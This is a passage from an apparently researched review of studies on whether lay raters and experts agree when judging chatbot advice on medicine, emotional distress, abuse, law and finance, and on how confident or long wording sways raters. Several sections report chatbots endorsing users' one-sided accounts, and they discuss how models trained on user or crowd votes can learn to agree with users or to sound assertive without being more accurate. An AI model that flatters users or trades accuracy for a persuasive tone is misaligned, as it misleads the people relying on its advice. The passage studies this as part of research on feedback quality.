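Disagreement within each group also limits how high these correlations could go. Afolabi and colleagues estimated the reliability of the averaged ratings at 0.49 for physicians and 0.50 for lay people, where 1 would mean no random disagreement. At that reliability, even two groups with identical underlying opinions would show a correlation of only about 0.5, the square root of 0.49 × 0.50. Gemini's 0.47 is therefore close to the highest value expected, and the low values for the other two models are weaker evidence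 that physicians and lay people differ than they appear to be.

The instructions may also have made lay ratings of trust less sensitive to accuracy. They defined trustworthiness as whether an answer sounds "reliable and believable", so the lay raters were judging how the answers came across. The physicians almost never reported an invented fact, and no model averaged below 3.4 for accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how lay people rate fairly good answers of varying quality, but gives little evidence of how they would rate a plainly wrong one.

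### Overall preferences between chatbots and doctors

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviewed ten studies published between 2023 and early 2025. Eight of them measured empathy or compassion. In the four studies that the reviewers could combine, answers written with AI scored about one standard deviation higher on empathy than physicians' answers, a large difference, although results varied a lot between studies.

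The review's findings on overall approval are less uniform. In a study by Kim and colleagues, lay people were more satisfied with ChatGPT's replies to patients than with physicians' replies (3.96 against 3.05). In a study by Maida and colleagues, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis found ChatGPT slightly more empathetic than neurologists but were no more satisfied with its answers. Participants with a college education were less likely to prefer ChatGPT.

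Not all of these ratings came from lay people. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, licensed clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer to the physician's 78.6% of the time. Richter and colleagues warn that patients may not detect harmful errors, but their evidence is the German study, in which patients were not asked to look for any.

A much larger comparison found that patients were warier of a chatbot than specialists were. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China, and had GPT-4 reply to the same patient messages. Three oncologists assessed both sets of replies as a panel, and 20 cancer patients rated them, two per consultation. The team separated requests to explain symptoms or test results from requests for help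 with treatment decisions.

| Rating | Explanations: oncologists | Explanations: GPT-4 | Decisions: oncologists | Decisions: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: fully accurate | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Panel: safe | 96.4% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| Patients: at least moderately trustworthy | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |

On treatment decisions, the panel found GPT-4 almost as accurate as the oncologists, but patients trusted it far less. On explanations, patients trusted the two equally, although the panel found a larger gap in accuracy. The paper reports a significant difference in accuracy only for decisions, but the two p-values appear to be swapped. A chi-square test on the published counts gives p-values of about 0.001 for explanations and about 0.1 for decisions. Patients' distrust therefore didn't match the errors the panel found.

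The two groups also disagreed about completeness and empathy. The panel judged GPT-4's advice on decisions to be about as complete as the oncologists' and somewhat more empathetic. Patients found it less complete and gave it a median of 2 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 4 for the oncologists.

The patients may have had good reasons. Many of the messages came from the oncologist's existing patients, who often leave out their medical history because the doctor knows it. GPT-4 saw only what the patient had written. When a patient with a history of breast cancer reported persistent back pain, GPT-4 attributed the pain to muscles or bones, whereas a physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. A reply that ignores someone's cancer may strike another cancer patient as untrustworthy even if it contains no obvious medical error. Bai and colleagues also suggest that the length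 of GPT-4's replies made the important information hard to find.

The panel may also have been too lenient. Two oncologists did the initial assessment of both sets of replies, more than 8,500 in all, in a study that ran for two months. Even with no days off, that is about 140 replies a day, which leaves little time to weigh a treatment plan. On the other hand, the patients may have marked the chatbot down because they recognised its style. The team removed GPT-4's disclaimers and showed the replies in random order, but otherwise left the text unchanged.

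### The kind of disagreement in each study

The most common finding is that lay people give high ratings even to answers in which physicians see a danger or an inaccuracy. The two groups often agree on whether they prefer a chatbot or a doctor overall, with the cancer consultations as the main exception.

| Study | Main result | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Lay people called 87% of low-accuracy answers valid, and 95% of high-accuracy ones | Flat scores, with high acceptance of doubtful answers |
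| *But it sounded confident* | 22% and 27% of lay people accepted two inaccurate answers | Limited false acceptance |
| Armbruster and colleagues | Both groups preferred GPT-4, but only specialists marked down the flagged answers | Shared preference between sources, flat scores for potential harm |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Lay trust varied little between models, and followed accuracy for only one of them | Mostly flat scores for trust |
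| Bai and colleagues | Patients distrusted treatment advice that oncologists rated as accurate | Lay raters stricter than specialists |

Lay people in these studies never chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the results don't directly measure whether they prefer wrong answers. Patients in the German study rated flagged GPT-4 answers and harmless ones alike, so they might well have picked the flagged answer about half the time if given a choice. They would have picked it more often only if it had some other advantage, such as a friendlier tone.

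The agreement between patients and specialists in the German study may also be less relevant to chatbot training than it seems. Both groups compared GPT-4's answers with doctors' answers, and rated GPT-4's as much friendlier and more useful. In RLHF, both answers usually come from language models, so such differences may be much smaller. The raters' task is then closer to comparing a safe GPT-4 answer with a flagged one, and the patients' ratings showed no difference between those.

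## Lay and expert ratings of emotional, safety, legal and financial advice

In programming and medicine, an expert who rejects an answer can usually point to a fact, such as a failing test or a missed diagnosis. A chatbot's advice about quarrels, abusive partners, landlords or savings can leave someone worse off without containing a false statement. Studies of such advice differ in what the experts judged, and in some, no expert judged the advice.

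### Replies to people in distress

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied how GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, replies to upset people. They had it answer each of 2,991 Reddit posts three times: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. They scored the replies for nine behaviours, which fell into three groups: soothing, reframing and endorsing.

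Suppose a user writes that a friend has cancelled dinner again and obviously doesn't respect them. Replying "It makes sense that you feel hurt" is soothing. "They may be under a lot of stress" is reframing, because it offers another way to see the event. "They clearly don't respect you" is endorsement, because it states the user's guess about the friend's motives as fact. Agreeing with the user about who is to blame is also endorsement.

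Endorsement is a risk rather than a factual error. The friend may lack respect, but the model has only one side of the story, which isn't enough to tell. Chi and colleagues worry that such replies entrench an interpretation that is distressing the user, and could make a conflict worse. They didn't measure any effect on users, and they accept that agreement can be appropriate, for instance when someone really was treated unfairly.

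To see what lay raters notice, the team showed 94 American adults one post each, with its three replies. About three people rated each of the 90 replies to the 30 posts, marking which behaviours it contained and scoring how helpful it was. Two raters with clinical training independently coded 60 of the 90 replies, and the team used the points on which both agreed as the expert reference.

The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of lay raters marked 18 of them, so sensitivity was 60%. The lay majority also reported endorsement in 14% of the cases where the trained raters agreed there was none, so specificity was 86%.

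| Behaviour | Sensitivity of lay majority | Specificity of lay majority | Agreement between the trained raters (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

The lay majority was about equally good at telling whether soothing, reframing and endorsement were present, but it reported soothing more readily than endorsement. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 145% for soothing, 147% for reframing and 146% for endorsement, compared with about 100% for random guessing. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Chi and colleagues' conclusion that endorsement is especially hard for lay raters to see. The sensitivity for endorsement is also uncertain, because with only 30 instances the true value could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

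The expert reference is also least reliable for endorsement. The trained raters agreed with one another at 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The average lay score agreed with the average expert score about as well (0.41), although averaging several people's scores tends to raise agreement. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another (0.08). Some of the endorsement they missed may therefore reflect random label error, but their general reluctance to report it looks more systematic.

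Lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the default replies, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. In the full set of replies, the friend instruction had increased endorsement and the therapist instruction had reduced it, but the two differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations. Even if each standard deviation of endorsement made a reply seem half a point more helpful, the friend's replies would gain only about 0.15 points over the therapist's, and the results can't rule out an effect that small. Comparing strongly endorsing replies with non-endorsing ones would test more directly whether lay raters like endorsement.

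These raters were also reading about other people's problems. The person who wrote the post might value agreement more than the raters did, which matters because a chatbot trained on its users' votes can learn to agree with them.

### Advice about abuse through technology

Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, examined chatbot advice for people whose partners use phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor and control them. They put questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier research to four chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two designed for victims of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. Two researchers rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, checking them against authoritative sources such as support organisations' websites.

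They found fault with 86% of the 268 answers. Some answers recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, as protection against spyware already on the phone. Many did not warn that an abuser who loses access to a device or account may escalate the abuse.

The team then asked 114 survivors of such abuse how confident they would feel following an answer and how difficult it would be. The researchers had rated 22 of the answers perfect, meaning fully accurate, complete and safe. The survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between perfect and imperfect answers.

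This result is weak evidence that survivors can't tell the difference, because the study had too few ratings to detect a modest one. Each answer received only three or four ratings, and the team split the 22 perfect answers by chatbot before comparing them. Aimee had two perfect answers, with about six ratings in total. Ratings of Aimee varied so much that an average of six ratings has a margin of error of about 0.6 points on the scale from 0 to 3, which is larger than the 0.37-point gap in confidence between the best-rated and worst-rated chatbots. GPT-4o had ten perfect answers, but its margin of error is still about 0.3 points.

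Stronger evidence would come from an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Chi and colleagues ran one for helpfulness. They decided in advance to treat friend and therapist as equivalent if their ratings differed by less than half a point, and found a plausible range of −0.08 to 0.27 for the difference. Prakash and colleagues ran no such test, and name the small number of perfect answers as a possible reason for their result.

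The researchers looked for errors, omissions and dangers, while the survivors considered whether they could carry out the advice. A complete answer may be harder to follow because it contains more steps. The team recorded 71 comments that an answer was overwhelming, most of them about Ruth, which added a standard introduction to every reply.

Survivors did notice some dangers, and they raised fear of retaliation 72 times in their comments. When GPT-4o suggested setting up a separate phone plan, one participant said their spouse paid the bills and would want to know why. The researchers had flagged the same kind of danger. Someone who has lived with an abusive partner may predict that partner's reaction better than a technical expert can.

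Comparing the chatbots gives a clearer sign that survivors and researchers disagreed. Survivors were most confident in Aimee's answers (2.35 out of 3), but the researchers judged 74% of them unsafe, the highest share of the four chatbots. They judged 54% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, the lowest share. However, survivors' confidence in Aimee was not significantly higher than in GPT-4o, so they seem to have rated the two similarly rather than preferred unsafe advice.

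### Lawyers' and chatbots' legal advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked lay people in the UK whether they would feel confident acting on legal advice. GPT-4o wrote short answers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property, and three lawyers answered the same questions, each covering one field. Each participant saw only one answer to each question, with half the answers coming from the lawyers and half from GPT-4o.

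| Participants | GPT-4o (1 to 9) | Lawyers (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 78 other people, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 50 people, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

The difference was significant in both groups that didn't know the source, but not in the group that did. The chatbot's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, and scored as harder to read on a standard formula, so extra length or easier reading can't explain its lead. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complex language for quality.

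The study didn't have experts judge the advice, so it can't show that people preferred worse answers. The published examples do give some reason for concern. In one, a user asked about a ticket issued under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted that name and described the offence as causing an obstruction. The lawyer suspected that the ticket referred to a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained what its section 5 prohibits. However, one example is weak evidence about the other 17 questions.

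Other studies give reasons not to assume that either side was better. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators scored GPT-4's advice on a consumer complaint higher than a human expert's. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models wrote judgments for an exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The jury at first found the texts formally correct, but every model ended up with zero points for its use of legal provisions. Lawyers can evidently share a lay reader's first impression, and their advantage may appear only when they check the cited law.

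Many users may never check the advice they get. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, analysed 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems, most of which don't mention any checking. The researchers infer that these users relied on lawyer-like wording and reassurance. That may be right, but people can check advice without mentioning it in a post.

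### Financial advice with an expert ranking

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) did use an expert's judgment as a reference in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*. Each participant played one of three investors, such as a cautious one who wanted steady dividends. Participants discussed four stocks with a chatbot based on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, then ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored how well the stocks suited each investor. The researchers measured how well the chatbot had advised a participant by how closely the participant's ranking agreed with the expert's.

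In one experiment, 31 people tried both an extroverted and a conscientious version of the chatbot. The extroverted one used more positive words and fewer uncertain ones, and seven participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful. The researchers found that it tended to overlook serious drawbacks of an investment. Participants' rankings correlated with the expert's at 0.12 after they used the extroverted version and 0.26 after the conscientious one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Yet participants were significantly more willing to use the extroverted version again (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7).

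The paper's abstract overstates its results. It reports that users were more satisfied with the extroverted version and trusted it more, despite its worse advice. The difference in satisfaction was not significant, and emotional trust differed significantly only among people whose preferences both versions had recorded reasonably well. The paper doesn't report a significant difference in the quality of guidance either. The gap of 0.14 is only about one standard error, because rankings of four stocks vary a lot by chance.

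A second experiment gives better evidence that users miss differences in quality. It compared a chatbot personalised to the investor's preferences with one that wasn't. When the chatbot had recorded most of the preferences correctly, personalisation significantly raised the correlation with the expert's ranking, from 0.11 to 0.48. Yet participants gave the two versions similar scores for understanding their needs (5.91 and 5.76). They did notice some difference, since across the whole experiment they rated the personalised version higher for providing financial knowledge. They were also acting out someone else's needs, so they had less reason to notice unsuitable advice.

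People don't always prefer chatbot-style financial advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) had 285 American adults rate advice that kept the same facts, reasoning and recommendation but imitated the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum. Without source labels, participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of ten measures, including trust and overall quality. The planner's style also came first when participants ranked all three, according to a fuller report on the experiment, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026). No expert rated the quality of the texts, and the recommendation didn't vary between styles, so the experiment can't show whether people recognise bad financial advice.

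### When the expert reference includes values

In all four fields, lay people gave similar or higher ratings to some advice that experts had reason to doubt, or that no expert had checked. But the two groups rarely answered the same question. Lay people mostly said whether advice seemed helpful or whether they would act on it, while experts looked for dangers, particular behaviours or a suitable investment. The study by Chi and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, because both groups looked for the same behaviours in the same replies. In these studies, as in the medical ones, lay people never chose between two answers that experts had ranked.

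Even a direct comparison would depend on what the experts value. *One Size Fits None* (2026) explains that financial suitability standards require an adviser to consider both a client's willingness to take risks and their capacity to bear losses. A client who wants a risky investment but couldn't afford to lose the money may therefore dislike advice that an expert considers correct. The expert can calculate the possible loss, but the rule that it should outweigh the client's wishes is a judgment about how far to protect people from their own choices.

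Emotional support involves a similar judgment. A therapist may want a reply to question the user's account, while the user may want it to take their side, as a loyal friend would. Clinical training helps someone recognise when a reply endorses the user's account and predict the effects, but it doesn't determine how much comfort is worth giving up for a more balanced view.

It can be unclear who counts as an expert. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), researchers recruited teachers, human resources staff, fitness coaches and counsellors to judge everyday advice on well-being. The researchers call them "experts" but concede that they may not technically be. Their experience may help them predict which advice people will follow, but if they and a lay rater disagree about whether someone should put family before work, there is no established correct answer to settle the disagreement.

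## Experiments that change how an answer sounds

When lay raters compare a chatbot's answer with one from a programmer, doctor or lawyer, the two answers differ in many ways at once. In the German medical study, GPT-4's advice was friendlier than the doctors', and the specialists judged it more correct, so the patients may have preferred it for either reason. Comparing a chatbot's right answers with its wrong ones has a similar problem, because a model may also write differently about topics on which it is less reliable.

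Researchers can isolate the effect of tone or length by changing it and keeping everything else the same. For example, they could show half the raters "This drug is safe during pregnancy" and the other half "I think this drug is safe during pregnancy, but I'm not certain". If they assign the versions at random, the wording is the only systematic difference between the two groups. The financial advice experiment with three writing styles took a similar approach.

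Tone can raise approval of both right and wrong answers, or make the two harder to tell apart. Suppose raters accept 80% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones when the answers sound cautious, and 90% and 55% when they sound assertive. Assertiveness adds 10 percentage points to both. If raters judge two answers independently and choose at random when they accept or reject both, the right answer wins 67.5% of comparisons when both answers have the same tone. It wins 62.5% if only the wrong answer is assertive, and 72.5% if only the right answer is. The damage to preference labels therefore depends partly on which answers tend to sound assertive.

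### Confidence, ease of reading and jargon

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone attribute this to a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

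Assuming that confident people know more is often reasonable, since they frequently do, and people can abandon the assumption when they see that the confidence was misplaced. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it than if the witness had been unsure, and that the unsure witness could even seem more credible afterward. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, and found that credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched the facts.

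People need feedback to make that correction. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of people in photographs with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right or wrong about the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each one. Confidence helped advisers who were right, but those who were confident and wrong received low credibility ratings.

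In a second study, where participants either got no feedback or had to pay for it, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying information about the past performance of advisers who sounded more confident. Raters of chatbot answers are usually in a similar position, because they rarely find out which answers were wrong.

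Text can also seem truer because it is easier to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements about which country a city is in. The students were more likely to judge a statement true when it appeared in a highly visible colour than in a paler one. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and legible lettering is only loosely comparable to a chatbot's clear prose.

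Irrelevant technical detail seems to have a larger effect, at least on some people. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues compared good explanations of psychological findings, which gave a reason, with bad ones, which only restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans or brain areas, which added nothing to the explanation. The neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

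In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the test online with 430 participants, who ranged from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. The team put the irrelevant neuroscience in a separate sentence, so the explanation itself kept the same wording. On average, participants rated good explanations only a little higher than bad ones (0.89 against 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3).

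The extra sentence raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. According to the team's statistical model, for someone with a high school diploma but no degree, it raised the rating about as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one. It barely changed the ratings from people with a science degree, and it slightly lowered those from neuroscientists. But expertise did not significantly improve people's ability to tell good explanations from bad ones, and some experts gave the restatements 2 or 3 points.

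The effect also depends on the example. When Väth and colleagues had 887 students in class rate explanations of a single finding, the good explanation scored 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2. They cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments by Bennett and McLaughlin, which found a mild effect among lay people overall. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that longer explanations and irrelevant neuroscience independently raised satisfaction.

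### Assertive and cautious chatbot answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how tone affects ratings of chatbots. They used news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, and recruited paid crowd workers through the research website Prolific.

They first tested which faults lower an answer's overall score. One group of workers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the user's request) lowered it much less. The workers who gave the overall scores weren't told to check facts and may not have noticed the errors, so this doesn't prove that they cared little about truth.

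A general impression of an answer can also influence judgments about its details. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed workers a text that the model had written for a different request. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they reported more factual errors in it too, even though the team had instructed them to judge facts regardless of the request.

In the main experiment, the team gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously and uncertainly, as if they didn't know the topic, or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Other instructions were to use simple or complex language. The models produced 1,500 texts, some without an added instruction. Separate groups of workers scored the texts' quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were. The three authors also checked 300 texts for each kind of error and used their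 own judgments as the expert reference.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: authors | Repetition: crowd | Repetition: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
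| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones, but the authors found more errors in the assertive texts. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the factual errors in assertive texts, compared with 57% in cautious texts and 21% in texts with no added instruction.

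These shares are rough because they come from small samples. The percentages match 14 texts with factual errors out of 57 assertive ones, and 6 out of 48 cautious ones. The crowd undercounted errors by 17 percentage points more in assertive texts than in cautious ones, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The undercount differed by only 6 points between assertive texts and those with no added instruction, and that difference could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a cautious tone makes raters more alert than that extra assertiveness makes them less alert.

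The instructions also changed the content of the answers. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious texts tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model wrote in its cautious reply that it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin instead, while its assertive reply gave a recipe. The texts that workers judged therefore differed in content as well as tone. The authors' checks correct for this only if the authors, who knew what the experiment was testing, were equally strict with both kinds of text.

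Texts that sounded more assertive received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Cautious texts scored worst, and the assertive instruction raised scores slightly. But the correlation doesn't show how much raters rewarded tone alone. A good answer may sound assertive because its content is clear and complete, and some of the cautious texts failed to provide what the user had asked for.

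Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality score. Command came from Cohere, where two of the three authors worked. The models also differed in size and training data, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A better test would compare versions of one model with and without RLHF. Researchers can also measure directly how reward models respond to tone.

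### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) controlled for correctness more tightly by keeping a model's answer to each question fixed and varying the explanation that came with it. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The team chose questions on which the models had varying levels of confidence, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly. Each of 301 participants saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right.

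The first 122 participants saw ordinary explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. If one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, participants would have been more confident in the correct one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would have been higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out much of the information about reliability that these probabilities contained.

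The other 179 participants saw responses that began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Across questions, each participant saw long explanations, short ones and statements of confidence with no explanation. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and the statements alone had about nine.

Participants had less confidence in an answer when the model expressed more doubt, and more confidence when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They would have picked the correct answer from a random pair 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the team's analysis favoured no real difference. Because length raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, it could help a long wrong answer beat a short right one in a preference comparison, although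 participants in this experiment judged each answer separately.

Changing the wording sometimes changed the content here too. In one example about colliding carts, the long "not sure" explanation included an argument that the carts might be moving in different directions, which gave readers a reason besides tone to doubt the answer. The versions without an explanation avoid this problem because they differ only in stated confidence.

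Expressing doubt helped when it matched the model's internal confidence. From ratings they had already collected, Steyvers and colleagues selected those where the model sounded unsure about answers it gave a low probability and sure about answers it gave a high one. In this subset, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations. Paying attention to tone is therefore not necessarily a mistake, if the tone reflects how likely the answer is to be right.

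Later experiments examined related questions but did not repeat these tests exactly. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect answers.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This resembles the result for longer explanations, although these participants were predicting the model's answers, not judging whether they were true.

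*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two sets of prediction problems. It found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well participants' confidence tracked their accuracy, but confidence tracked accuracy better on one set of problems than on the other. The first result is compatible with the findings of Steyvers and colleagues, since a longer explanation can raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike without changing how well confidence distinguishes between them.

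### Cheap cues, missing knowledge and lack of time

Tone and length may influence raters because raters use them as a quick guide to quality, don't know enough to judge the content, or lack the time or motivation to check it. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies.

In the experiments on length, participants trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read superficially and relied on simple cues such as length. Programmers in the Purdue interviews likewise said that they had missed errors because explanations seemed complete and logical. In the experiments with advisers, people relied less on confidence once they had seen confident advisers be wrong, so trusting confidence seems to be a default that people can correct.

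A lack of knowledge would explain why irrelevant neuroscience impressed novices more than experts. It also limited participants in the multiple-choice experiments, who could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know the correct one. The answers they gave after seeing the model's were about as accurate as the model's. When they rejected the model's answer, their replacement was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time. Even when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants did not choose more accurate answers.

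However, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were not significantly better at judging the model's answers on it. With GPT-3.5, they would have picked the correct answer from a random pair 60% of the time, compared with 58% for the others. Self-ratings are a crude measure of knowledge, and few participants rated theirs highly, so a test with specialists might give a different result.

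Lack of knowledge is also a poor explanation for some of the errors that crowd workers missed. In the tone experiment, the researchers found repetition in 10.5% of assertive texts, while crowd workers reported it in 1.2%. Anyone can notice repetition, and checking a summary against its article takes careful reading rather than specialist training. The researchers weren't specialists in most of the topics either, so they may have found more factual errors mainly because they checked more carefully.

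The crowd workers had little time. They earned £0.60 per pair of texts and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, the worker had to check both texts for seven kinds of error and was supposed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. But Hosking and colleagues didn't vary the pay or the time, so their study can't show how many more errors workers would have found with more of either. Lack of time also can't explain the results for trivia questions, because the researchers told participants not to look up the answers.

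The second study by Sah and colleagues suggests how these causes work together. Confident advisers kept their influence when checking them cost something, and their confidence also made people less interested in checking. Similarly, an assertive chatbot answer could seem more likely to be right and make a rater feel that a search is unnecessary. Checking is harder for raters who don't know the subject, so they have more reason to rely on tone.

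An easily judged cue probably gives raters' errors a common direction. Raters who knew nothing and guessed at random would produce only random label error, but the error becomes systematic if they all choose the longer or more assertive answer when unsure.

Specialist raters should help most with errors that only specialists can recognise, while more time and better tools should help with those anyone could find. Instructions may also help. Crowd workers who first checked a text for specific errors gave overall scores that agreed more closely with the errors found, though part of this could reflect raters staying consistent with their earlier marks. Researchers could separate the effects of expertise, wording and checking time by giving lay raters and specialists the same right and wrong answers in cautious and assertive wording, with and without time to check them.

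## Studies where lay raters agree with experts, or experts prefer the worse answer

In the German medical study, patients and specialists both preferred GPT-4's answers to doctors', and among the Purdue programmers, familiarity with a topic was not significantly related to missing errors. Neither result shows a clear split between lay raters who are fooled and experts who are reliable. In some other studies, less experienced raters made the same choices as experts, and in others the experts themselves seemed to favour answers for their length or formatting.

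### Agreement on the better answer but not on the errors

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 with physicians on 70 questions about drug treatment. Physicians had sent all but two of the questions to an advice service at Hannover Medical School in 2023. Three evaluators read both answers to each question, chose the better one and noted whether either contained a factual error.

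| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer | Found an error in the physician's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beginner" | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| "Advanced" | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| "Expert" | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The study's "beginner" was a hospital doctor with one year of professional experience, the "advanced" evaluator had four years, and the "expert", a specialist in clinical pharmacology, had 23. All three were qualified doctors, so none was a lay rater on drug treatment. The study shows that a junior doctor can match a specialist's choices, but it doesn't show that a patient could.

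The evaluators agreed much less about errors (0.49) than about preference (0.94), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Error detection didn't steadily improve with experience, since the beginner reported more errors in ChatGPT's answers than the advanced evaluator did.

The three raters also rejected answers without finding errors in them. The beginner found no errors in 38 of ChatGPT's answers, yet preferred the physician's answer in at least 37 of those cases. They would therefore have produced almost identical preference labels while disagreeing about which answers were wrong. Some of the errors were serious. For example, ChatGPT described Actrapid, a type of insulin, as a painkiller.

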